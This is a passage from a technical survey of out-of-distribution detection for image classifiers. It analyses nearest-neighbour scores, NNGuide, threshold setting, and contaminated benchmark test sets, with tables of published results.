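With a small $k$, the score depends on a few stored images, any of which may be unusual. Increasing $k$ reduces the effect of any one image but brings in images further from the input. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

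The ImageNet value of $k$ = 1,000 is surprisingly large, since each class has at most about 1,300 training images. If a class of that size split evenly into two clusters, the 1,000th neighbour of an ordinary member would come from outside its own cluster. In the vehicle example, the car at 2 degrees would then score 0.208, the cosine of its 78-degree angle to a boat, while the novel object would still score 0.766, so the ranking would again be wrong. The advantage over class means in that example therefore depends on $k$ being smaller than the cluster. With $k$ = 1,000, the score probably behaves more like a distance to a whole class than its name suggests.

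The best $k$ also depends on the number of stored images. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, about 13 per class, the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10. Detection was only slightly worse, with the contrastive network's FPR95 rising from 38.5% to 39.2%.

Choosing $k$ is difficult in practice, and there is no agreed default. Yang and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark and pick it using a validation set of OOD images, which someone deploying a classifier may not have. In medical image segmentation, *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) searched over eight values from 2 to 256.

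A smaller bank saves a lot of memory. The full ImageNet bank holds about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One percent of it takes about 105 megabytes. CTM stores 1,000 class means, which take about 8 megabytes.

Search time looks negligible or considerable depending on which steps are timed. Sun and colleagues measured the whole process, including the pass through the network, at 7.04 milliseconds per image for the energy score, 10.31 for nearest neighbours with the full bank and 7.04 with 1% of it. Yang and colleagues timed only the step from features to scores. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, the maximum logit took 1.45 seconds for the test data and k-nearest neighbours took 30.17. Their own detector took 10.13 seconds using cosines, but it also kept only half the bank, so its speed advantage over k-nearest neighbours isn't due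 to the faster formula alone.

### What the theoretical guarantee assumes

The neighbour distance doubles as an estimate of how densely ID features fill the space around an input. Draw a ball around $\hat z$ that just reaches its $k$-th neighbour, at distance $r_k$. The ball contains $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors. Normalised features with $m$ entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has $m-1$ dimensions, so the patch of surface inside the ball has a size proportional to $r_k^{m-1}$. Dividing the share of vectors by the size of the patch gives

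$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. A short distance means a high density.

Now suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in use are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is ID is

$$P(\text{ID}\mid x) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The best possible detector would apply a cut-off to this probability. Because $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, Sun and colleagues assume that OOD features never appear where ID features are dense and are equally likely to appear anywhere else. Under this assumption, the probability never falls as the ID density rises, and they prove that a suitable cut-off on $r_k$ makes the same decisions as a cut-off on the estimated probability.

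Near-OOD inputs violate this assumption. A fox, for example, lands near the dogs in feature space, perhaps among them, rather than at a random point. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a separate result for far OOD, but that result also requires an assumption about location, that ID and OOD data lie more than a fixed distance apart.

The theorem also concerns the *estimated* density, which approaches the true density as $k$ grows and $k/n$ shrinks, with an error on the order of $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)} + k^{-1/2}$. For ImageNet, with $k$ = 1,000, $n$ = 1.28 million and $m$ = 2,048, the first term is about 0.997, and halving it would require a bank roughly $2^{2047}$ times larger. The theorem therefore gives a reason to consider the score sensible, but the evidence that it works on real networks has to come from experiments.

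### Inputs that lie between classes

Yang and colleagues tested the neighbour score and the maximum logit on convolutional networks, using OpenOOD's near and far sets. These are the AUROCs:

| Training set | Neighbours, near | Maximum logit, near | Neighbours, far | Maximum logit, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 91.1 |
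| ImageNet-1k | 71.1 | 76.5 | 90.2 | 89.6 |

Nearest-neighbour scores do better on far OOD in every case, but worse on near OOD in every case except CIFAR-10. That exception may depend on the network. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set. The neighbour score accepted 58.3% of the OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 50.6% for the energy score.

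One reason is that the score discards the neighbours' labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 that labels an 8 as a 3, although the 8 lies closer to the 2s in feature space. That conflict is a good hint that the input is out-of-distribution, but a detector based only on distance can't use it.

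Yang and colleagues' own remedy is a second bank, which collects the most suspicious inputs seen during use and lowers the score of any input that resembles them. Adding it raised the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 82.4% to 93.6%, but the near-OOD AUROC only from 80.2% to 82.1%. With this bank, an input's score also depends on which inputs came before it.

### Mislabelled and unusual images in the bank

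A wrong label doesn't directly affect the score. A dog labelled "cat" is still a stored example of a dog, and other dogs will still be close to it. An image that belongs to none of the classes does more harm. If the training set contains a fox by mistake, then with $k$ = 1 every similar fox will score as in-distribution, whereas with $k$ = 50 the training set would have to contain about fifty such foxes for this to happen.

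Wrong labels do their damage while the network is learning its features. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean and noisy labels and tested 20 detectors on each. On CIFAR-10, the neighbour score's best AUROC was 93.6% with clean labels, 90.1% when crowd workers had mislabelled 9% of the images, and 86.3% when they had mislabelled 40%. MSP fell from 91.3% to 85.2% and then 82.5%. Detectors based on feature distances generally coped best, but on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the neighbour score still lost almost eight points. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, therefore clean up the features during training, by correcting the loss for label errors and separating the class structure from outliers, before they measure neighbour distances.

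Correctly labelled images can also have extreme features. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that such features in an ImageNet bank lay closer to near-OOD features than to ID ones. Their method computes the mean of each feature dimension over the bank and moves stored values that are too far from it back to a cut-off. This lowered the neighbour score's FPR95 by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, which they count as near OOD, without raising it on textures. Yang and colleagues instead built the bank from the most confidently classified crops of the training images, keeping the best half in each class. This cut the far-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 from 30.4% to 27.0%.

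### Small classes

Detectors tend to wrongly flag more inputs from rare classes, even when the labels are correct and the features are good. If a class has 20 training images and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour of an ordinary member always belongs to another class. Even with a smaller $k$, a rare class's images tend to be further apart than a common class's, so a shared threshold will flag more of its genuine members. The density formula has the same bias, because a class with a tenth of the images gets a tenth of the density if its features spread over an equally large area.

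*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) defines a distance to the $k$-th neighbour within a single class, using logits instead of features. This keeps examples from other classes from counting as neighbours for a rare class, but $k$ can be no larger than the number of examples in the smallest class.

### Features with many dimensions

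In a space with very many dimensions, random points are nearly the same distance from one another, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the others. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 random points in a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube containing ten of them needs sides 99.58% as long as the full cube's. Trained features are far from random, and the neighbour score clearly works on them, but irrelevant dimensions could still make near and far points harder to tell apart.

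One method trains the network to compute each class's logit from only the feature entries most relevant to the input. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, using a quarter of the entries lowered the neighbour score's FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%. Choosing entries at random gave 42.2%, and using only 5% of the entries made detection worse again. Since this training changes the features themselves, the gain doesn't prove that the number of dimensions was the original problem.

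Cutting too much is a danger of its own. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses networks whose features keep almost nothing except the directions that separate the training classes. By the triangle inequality, the $k$-th neighbour distances of two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between their features:

$$|r_k(z) - r_k(z')| \le \|z - z'\|$$

If a novel input differs from a familiar one only in directions that the network has discarded, the two have nearly the same features and therefore nearly the same scores. Changing $k$ or improving the feature bank cannot then separate them.

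## Using neighbours to correct a classifier's confidence

A classifier's confidence is a poor measure of how far an input lies from the training data, and a neighbour score does not use what the classifier learned about class boundaries. To combine them, Park and colleagues proposed Nearest Neighbor Guidance (NNGuide) in 2023. It multiplies a *base score*, a confidence computed from the logits, by the input's similarity to training images that the classifier was confident about. The default base score is the negative energy.

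The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the training images, 1% by default, and store their normalised features as the feature bank.
2. Store each image's base score $s_i$ next to its feature.
3. For a new input with feature $z$, compute the cosine between $z$ and every stored feature, and multiply each cosine by the stored $s_i$.
4. Average the $k$ largest products, with $k$ = 10 by default. This average is the guidance term $G(x)$.
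5. Multiply the input's own base score by $G(x)$.

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}\cos(z_{(i)},z), \qquad S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x)=S_{\text{base}}(x)\,G(x)$$

The index $(i)$ ranks the images in the bank by the products rather than the cosines, so the selected "neighbours" aren't always the closest stored images. For ImageNet, the bank holds about 12,800 images, and storing each image's confidence adds only one number.

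The base score must not be negative. If it were, greater similarity to the training data would lower the final score instead of raising it. The maximum logit and the negative energy are both non-negative if the largest logit is at least zero.

### An example with one neighbour

Suppose the bank has two entries, A with confidence 10 and B with confidence 4, and $k$ = 1. Two test inputs both have a base score of 12, so the energy alone cannot separate them.

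| Input | Cosine with A, product | Cosine with B, product | Guidance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.8, 8 | 0.95, 3.8 | 8 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Distant | 0.2, 2 | 0.1, 0.4 | 2 | 12 × 2 = 24 |

The nearby input now ranks well above the distant one. Its closest stored image is B, which a plain neighbour search would have picked, but NNGuide picks A because A's higher confidence outweighs its wider angle.

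Park and colleagues argue that this weighting reduces the influence of outliers in the training set. If an image of a fox is mislabelled "dog" and the classifier is unsure about it, the image gets little weight. This protection is only partial, because the classifier trained on that image and may well have learned to label it "dog" with high confidence.

### What the method guarantees for distant inputs

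Park and colleagues prove that an input far enough from the bank gets a score of zero or less. The proof again uses the relation between distance and angle, $\|\hat z-\hat z_i\|^2 = 2-2\cos(z_i,z)$.

If the input is at least $\sqrt 2$ away from every vector in the bank, every squared distance is at least 2, so every cosine is at most zero. The stored confidences are nonnegative, so each product of a confidence and a cosine is also at most zero, and so is the average of these products, $G(x)$. Multiplying $G(x)$ by a nonnegative base score gives $S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x)\le 0$.

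The published proposition mistakenly requires a distance of at least 2, because Park and colleagues leave out the square in the relation above. Two vectors of length 1 are 2 apart only if they point in opposite directions, so an input could meet the printed condition only if all the vectors in the bank were identical. The argument works with $\sqrt 2$, which is presumably what Park and colleagues meant.

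For many networks, even the corrected guarantee applies to almost no inputs. A ResNet-50 computes its features by averaging the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. The cosine between two such features can't be negative, so no two normalised features are more than $\sqrt 2$ apart. An input can reach that distance from the whole bank only if every feature entry it activates is zero for all 12,800 stored images, which will practically never happen. The guarantee applies more widely for a vision transformer, whose features can have negative entries.

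The same reasoning gives a more useful bound. If $d$ is the distance to the closest vector in the bank, $d$ is at most $\sqrt 2$, and $s_{\max}$ is the largest stored confidence, then

$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x)\le S_{\text{base}}(x)\; s_{\max}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

The score shrinks as the input moves away from the bank in angle, but the bound still includes the input's own base score, which has no upper limit. Making a feature five times longer leaves all its cosines unchanged and multiplies its energy score by roughly five. In the example, the distant input would then have a base score of about 60 and a final score of 120, higher than the nearby input's 96. Guidance reduces an inflated confidence by a factor but does not bound it, so Park and colleagues' description of NNGuide as assigning bounded low values to far-OOD inputs is too strong.

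One remedy, called ReAct, clips unusually large feature entries at a cut-off before computing any score. With a ResNet-50, it lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 across four OOD sets from 26.9% to 19.7%.

The NNGuide implementation in PyTorch-OOD, a library of OOD detectors, can also make the problem worse because it uses raw inner products instead of cosines (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nnguide*). A feature's length then enters the score twice, once through the guidance and once through the base score, so a feature five times longer scores roughly 25 times higher. The implementation also builds its bank from all the images it receives, whereas the original method samples 1%. Its results may differ noticeably from the published ones.

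The proposition also covers inputs close to the bank. If the $k$ selected entries all lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input and all have a confidence above $M$, the correctly squared version of the argument gives

$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) > M\,S_{\text{base}}(x)\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

If instead none of their confidences exceeds $\delta$, the score is at most $\delta\,S_{\text{base}}(x)$. Park and colleagues conclude that guidance raises scores in the middle of a class relative to those near a class boundary, where the stored confidences are low. This should help with near-OOD inputs such as the fox.

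However, the way NNGuide selects neighbours works against this effect. The guidance averages the largest products available, so adding an image to the bank can never lower it. An input surrounded by doubtful training images can therefore still get strong guidance from a confident image at a moderate angle, as the nearby input did from A. The reduction near boundaries happens only if there are few such images.

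### Results on four ImageNet networks

Park and colleagues tested NNGuide on two convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k and on two pretrained networks that were then fully fine-tuned, a ViT-B/16 and a large convolutional network called RegNet-Y/16GF. The table gives the average FPR95 and then the average AUROC over five OOD sets: iNaturalist, textures, two collections of scenes, and a broad mixture of photographs called OpenImage-O. ViM, another detector in the comparison, combines the logits with a measure of how far a feature lies outside the main directions of the training features.

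| Score | ResNet-50, from scratch | MobileNetV2, from scratch | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | RegNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01 / 90.80 | 88.70 / 68.85 | 38.44 / 89.01 | 24.73 / 93.08 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 42.73 / 90.19 | 74.24 / 75.22 | 54.45 / 87.62 | 31.26 / 91.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.58 / 90.93 | 64.87 / 80.29 | 39.34 / 91.73 | 32.15 / 93.07 |
| ViM | 29.86 / 93.00 | 76.27 / 73.59 | 35.16 / 91.04 | 21.39 / 94.89 |
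| NNGuide | 27.81 / 92.89 | 65.92 / 81.26 | 34.20 / 92.14 | 16.53 / 95.89 |

NNGuide had the lowest FPR95 of the ten detectors compared on every network except MobileNetV2, where the Mahalanobis distance was about one point better. NNGuide's lead over ViM was small on the ResNet-50 and the ViT, and ViM had a slightly higher AUROC on the ResNet-50.

On the ViT, the plain nearest-neighbour score did worse than energy on all five OOD sets, yet multiplying energy by the guidance term improved it on all five. A weaker score can improve a stronger one, provided the two make different mistakes. But the combination isn't always better than both of its parts. On the ResNet-50, NNGuide accepted 24.9% of the textures as in-distribution, compared with 17.5% for neighbours alone and 39.3% for energy alone. For images that look nothing like any training image, including the classifier's confidence mostly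 made detection worse.

The table suggests that fine-tuning may hurt neighbour scores, though the evidence from NNGuide is mixed. The FPR95 of plain neighbours is higher than energy's by 16.0 points on the fine-tuned ViT and 6.5 on the fine-tuned RegNet. Of the two networks trained from scratch, it is only 2.7 points higher on the ResNet-50 and 14.5 points lower on MobileNetV2. NNGuide also improves on energy by less on the fine-tuned networks (4.2 points on the ViT and 8.2 on the RegNet) than on the ResNet-50 (12.2) and MobileNetV2 (22.8). But energy already had a low FPR95 on the RegNet, and NNGuide cut it by a third, about the same proportion as on the ResNet-50.

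This may not be an effect of fine-tuning, because the four networks also differ in architecture, size, accuracy and pretraining. Their pretraining differs by more than the paper indicates. Park and colleagues write that both fine-tuned networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the accuracies they report, 85.3% and 86.01%, match those of versions pretrained on other data. PyTorch's documentation pages for the two networks, *vit_b_16* and *regnet_y_16gf*, list accuracies of 85.304% and 86.012% for versions that started from SWAG weights. Hugging Face's *Model card for regnety_160.swag_lc_in1k* describes SWAG as pretraining on about 3.6 billion Instagram images and their hashtags. The two networks had therefore probably seen many images of the kinds that the tests count as novel.

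The ResNet-50 is also unusual. Park and colleagues took it from Sun and colleagues' code repository. The energy score accepted 58.4% of the OOD images on Sun and colleagues' ordinary network, but only 39.6% in Park and colleagues' test on the same four OOD sets. This suggests that Park and colleagues used Sun and colleagues' contrastive network, which favours neighbour scores.

The PyTorch page for the ViT-B/16 lists both the fully fine-tuned version and one with the frozen SWAG backbone and a new linear classifier. Running the same detectors on both would have been a much closer comparison, and close to a before-and-after test of fine-tuning, although the two versions take images of different sizes.

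### Which parts of the formula matter

Park and colleagues removed or replaced parts of NNGuide on the ResNet-50 and, in an appendix, on the fine-tuned RegNet. These are the average FPR95s over the same five OOD sets:

| Variant | ResNet-50 | RegNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the $k$-th neighbour | 42.73 | 31.26 |
| Average cosine with the $k$ nearest | 43.96 | 25.39 |
| Energy | 40.01 | 24.73 |
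| Energy × cosine with the $k$-th neighbour | 33.53 | 19.23 |
| Energy × average cosine (no confidence scaling) | 36.23 | 17.78 |
| Guidance term alone | 30.31 | 22.30 |
| Energy × Mahalanobis-based guidance | 37.19 | 23.08 |
| Full NNGuide | 27.81 | 16.53 |

On the ResNet-50, leaving out the stored confidences makes the largest difference, raising the FPR95 by 8.4 points. The guidance term alone, without the test input's own base score, already reaches an FPR95 of 30.31%. The ranking by AUROC is slightly different, with the plain product of energy and neighbour cosine at 92.2% and the guidance term alone at 91.6%.

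On the fine-tuned RegNet, by contrast, removing the stored confidences worsens the result by only 1.3 points. Most of the improvement over energy comes from multiplying it by a neighbour similarity, and the guidance term alone does worse than this plain product. So the paper's main claim for its design, that confidence scaling is a significant factor, is well supported on the other network but only weakly supported on this one.

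In the second row of the table, an average over the $k$ nearest neighbours replaces the $k$-th neighbour. This makes plain neighbours slightly worse on the ResNet-50, which was trained from scratch, but improves them by almost six points on the fine-tuned RegNet. They then trail energy by only 0.7 points on the RegNet, compared with 4.0 on the ResNet-50, and their AUROC on the RegNet is higher than energy's (93.6% against 93.1%). Neighbours had looked weak on the RegNet largely because of how the detector summarised them. There is no matching result for the ViT, where the gap was much wider.

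The paper also reports variants that add the two scores or take the larger or smaller one. Adding them does about as well as multiplying, with 34.03% on the ResNet-50 and 19.62% on the RegNet. Taking the larger score gives almost exactly the same results as neighbours alone, and taking the smaller gives almost exactly the same results as energy alone. The neighbour score was evidently larger than the energy score for nearly every input, even after the rescaling meant to make them comparable.

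The bank size and $k$ need little tuning. Park and colleagues varied the bank from 0.5% to 100% of the training set and $k$ from 1 to 5,000, and found that the FPR95 on ImageNet stayed fairly stable once $k$ was at least 10.

### Where guidance adds little

NNGuide's gains nearly disappear on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the average FPR95 was 66.27% for the energy score, 70.07% for the nearest-neighbour score and 64.56% for NNGuide. Park and colleagues attribute this to the network, which reached only 75.7% accuracy and probably had poor logits and features.

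The default settings may be partly responsible. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 1% bank holds about five per class. With $k$ = 10, at least half of a typical input's neighbours must come from other classes. The ImageNet bank holds about 13 images per class, so all ten neighbours can come from the input's own class. Testing a larger bank on CIFAR-100 would take little compute, but the paper reports the effect of bank size only for ImageNet.

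CIFAR-10 is a case where guidance can be the wrong choice. Using a 10% bank, Park and colleagues got these results, again with FPR95 first:

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 48.24 / 87.36 | 44.91 / 88.86 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 49.58 / 90.48 | 43.30 / 92.83 |
| NNGuide | 47.77 / 87.86 | 44.65 / 89.57 |

NNGuide barely improves on energy, and plain nearest-neighbour detection has a clearly higher AUROC on both near and far OOD. According to the paper, the features already form well-separated groups with only ten classes, so neighbours can detect near-OOD inputs without help from the classifier. If so, multiplying by the energy mainly reintroduces the energy score's errors.

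NNGuide generally depends heavily on its base score. Across five base scores, the FPR95 of the guided score correlated with that of the base score at between 0.94 and 0.995. It also correlated strongly with the FPR95 of the plain nearest-neighbour score when the base score was energy (0.92), but only at 0.41 when it was GradNorm, a score based on gradient size that did very badly on some of the networks. Good features therefore help much less when the confidence they correct is poor.

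The same pattern appears on a single network tested with ImageNet-O, a set of images designed to defeat classifier confidence. With a ViT-B/16, energy accepted 41.3% of these images and guided energy 41.7%, although guidance raised the AUROC slightly, from 90.5% to 91.0%. ViM worked better as the base score, accepting 36.8% on its own and 33.1% with guidance, even though Park and colleagues had found that guidance does little for ViM on their main ImageNet tests.

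## Setting a threshold and testing a detector fairly

Researchers compute FPR95 with a threshold that accepts exactly 95% of the ID test images, which they can do because they have those images in hand. Anyone deploying a detector has to fix the threshold beforehand, using other images:

1. Set aside ID images that played no part in training the network or building the detector.
2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
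3. Place the threshold so that 5% of the scores fall below it. With 1,000 images, that is the 51st lowest score.

Setting the threshold requires no OOD images, which Sun and colleagues count as an advantage of their neighbour score. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of $n$ held-out ID images, the share of future ID inputs it accepts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/n}$. That is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 images and 2.2 for 100, so a threshold based on 100 images could easily accept 91% or 99% of future ID inputs.

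Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the detector tends to score them as more typical than new ID images. If a nearest-neighbour detector uses $k$ = 1 and a full feature bank, every training image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag practically every new input. A larger $k$ or a smaller bank mostly removes this problem, but the network was still trained on these images, so their features tend to lie closer to the class means and their logits tend to be higher than those of new images. A threshold that accepts 95% of training images will therefore usually accept fewer than 95% of new ID inputs.

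### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and has an FPR95 of 30%, and that 100 of the next 10,000 inputs are OOD. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and correctly flags 70 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 70 of its 565 alarms, or about one in eight, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of the familiar inputs and a share $F$ of the novel ones, then

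$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

A better score would hardly help here, because even a detector that caught all 100 novel inputs would raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, and only one alarm in six would be correct. Lowering the threshold to accept 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 99. If the detector then caught only 40 novel inputs, more than one alarm in four would be correct, but it would miss 60 novel inputs instead of 30.

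Whether one in eight is acceptable depends on what each alarm leads to. The detector may be fine if an alarm takes a person a few seconds to check, but useless if an alarm stops a production line. It also reduces the share of novel inputs from 1% of all inputs to about 0.3% of those it accepts.

### When familiar inputs change

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only while familiar inputs resemble the held-out images. Park and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Its images are somewhat harder, and the four classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 4.5 points lower on them. The table gives the average FPR95 over the same five OOD sets, first with the original ID test images and then with ImageNet-V2.

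| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | RegNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01 → 44.68 | 38.44 → 47.03 | 24.73 → 32.86 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 42.73 → 44.57 | 54.45 → 57.98 | 31.26 → 33.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.58 → 47.85 | 39.34 → 42.99 | 32.15 → 36.58 |
| ViM | 29.86 → 33.11 | 35.16 → 39.13 | 21.39 → 28.02 |
| NNGuide | 27.81 → 30.78 | 34.20 → 41.73 | 16.53 → 21.97 |

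The OOD images and their scores are the same in both tests. FPR95 rises only because the threshold has to drop to accept 95% of the harder ID images. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold would instead accept as many novel inputs as before but flag more familiar ones. If it flagged 8% of the familiar inputs instead of 5%, the 495 false alarms in the earlier example would rise to 792, and only one alarm in twelve would be correct.

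The change hurt energy more than neighbour distances. Energy's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 0.9 on the fine-tuned RegNet and from 16.0 to 11.0 on the fine-tuned ViT. NNGuide, which depends on energy, lost its lead over ViM on the ViT. One possible reason is that the classifier is less confident about harder photographs even when their features stay close to stored examples. Part of the weakness of neighbour scores on these fine-tuned networks may therefore come from testing with ID images that closely match the training set.

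Zhang and colleagues include this kind of change in the full-spectrum tests of OpenOOD v1.5. These tests add ImageNet-V2, digitally corrupted photographs and pictures in other styles to the ID test images, and a detector should accept them all. Every current approach performed considerably worse in this setting.

### One detector with two published scores

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, k-nearest neighbours has an average FPR95 of 54.32% in the CTM paper (Nguyen et al.) and 42.73% in the NNGuide paper (Park et al.). The CTM paper averages over four OOD test sets and the NNGuide paper over five, but this explains almost none of the gap, because the NNGuide paper's average on the four shared sets is 43.22%.

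Bank size doesn't explain the difference either. Nguyen and colleagues presumably copied their 54.32% from Sun and colleagues, whose published results for a 1% bank match theirs to the second decimal on every OOD set. Park and colleagues also use a 1% bank by default, and Sun and colleagues got nearly the same result, 54.68%, with the full bank.

That leaves the network's weights. These are the FPR95s of the neighbour score on the four shared sets:

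| Network | ID accuracy | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, ordinary training | 75.08 | 59.08 | 69.53 | 77.09 | 11.56 | 54.32 |
| Park and colleagues | 78.73 | 37.53 | 54.57 | 63.34 | 17.45 | 43.22 |
| Sun and colleagues, contrastive training | 79.10 | 30.83 | 48.91 | 60.02 | 16.97 | 39.18 |

The results in the middle row are much closer to those of the contrastive network than to those of the ordinary one, in accuracy and on every OOD set. This fits the earlier suspicion that Park and colleagues used the contrastive weights. A difference of about four points remains unexplained and could come from details such as image preprocessing.

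The choice of weights matters as much as the choice of detector. CTM beat k-nearest neighbours by 15.43 points on ImageNet, and switching from ordinary to contrastive weights improves the k-nearest-neighbour score by 15.14 points. A paper that copies its baseline scores from elsewhere can therefore report a large gain that comes partly from its network.

Differences in network weights don't explain every discrepancy. On the same four datasets, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 87.4% with Sun and colleagues' ordinary network, 63.2% with their contrastive one and 46.3% in the NNGuide paper. If the NNGuide paper used that same contrastive network, its implementation of the distance must differ from theirs.

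### Known classes in the OOD test sets

An OOD test set should contain no object that the classifier was trained to recognise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet for such objects, leaving out unclear cases, and introduced a clean set, NINCO.

| OOD set | Images showing a known class | Role in OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet-1k |
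|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | none |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | near OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | far OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | none |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | far OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | far OOD |
| NINCO | none found | near OOD |

Some of these images belong to a category that overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, Places has hayfields and ImageNet has hay. Others happen to include an object from an ImageNet class, like the zebras among the striped images in Textures.

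This contamination penalises good classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as correctly flagging the image.

Known objects in the test sets also raise the FPR95 that a good detector should have. An ideal detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects and flags everything else would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places and 24% on Textures. Yet the neighbour score accepted only 10.9% of the texture images on Sun and colleagues' ordinary network. If the estimate that 25.6% of texture images show a known class is right, the neighbour score must have flagged more than half of those images. CTM and k-nearest neighbours led energy in several earlier comparisons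 because of their results on Textures, so part of that lead came from wrongly flagging images of known classes.

Contamination can also hide an advantage of distance-based scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four OOD sets, a ViT's detection results improved more with the Mahalanobis distance than with MSP on all four. On Places, FPR95 fell by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 19.6 points with MSP.

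NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. All candidate images were checked by hand, and any doubtful ones were discarded. With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat MSP on this set, but k-nearest neighbours did much worse than MSP. Contaminated test images therefore can't be the whole reason that neighbour scores look weak on fine-tuned transformers.

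An average over NINCO still hides large differences between classes. The ViT with the Mahalanobis distance had the best average of all the combinations Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. They therefore recommend publishing results for each OOD class.

OpenOOD v1.5 only partly fixes the contamination. For ImageNet, it adds NINCO and leaves out Places, but keeps SSB-hard and Textures. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is really ID and scores like other ID images, even an ideal detector gets an AUROC of only about 79% there, because it can do no better than chance on those images. Averaging that with a perfect score on NINCO gives a maximum near-OOD AUROC of about 90%. The best post-hoc detector on ResNet-50 reached 78.2%, which leaves about 12 points for improvement,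 rather than the 22 implied by a maximum of 100%.

Conversely, some ID test images are actually OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3%, belong to no ImageNet class. A perfect detector would rank these lowest, so they would make up about a quarter of the 5% of ID images it is allowed to reject.

### Tuning on the test set and classes seen in pretraining

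Many detectors have settings, such as $k$, and researchers who choose the values that work best on the test's OOD images will overstate how well the detector performs. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers that tuned this way, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis detector. Nguyen and colleagues may also have done this when choosing $k$ for the CTM paper's CIFAR tests, since they mention no validation set, but their choice favoured CTM's competitor.

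OpenOOD v1.5 has separate validation images for tuning, and their OOD classes don't overlap with those in the test set. The OOD validation images for CIFAR come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Tuning on these is much fairer than tuning on the test images, but one of the far-OOD test sets also comes from OpenImage-O, so the chosen settings may suit that kind of photograph especially well.

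Separating the test classes from the tuning classes doesn't help if the backbone was pretrained on the test classes. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, use the term PT-OOD for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes but closely resemble the pretraining data in appearance and content. The labels "near" and "far" don't capture this resemblance, because they describe only the distance from the ID classes. For example, a fox is near OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs whether or not the pretraining data included thousands of foxes.

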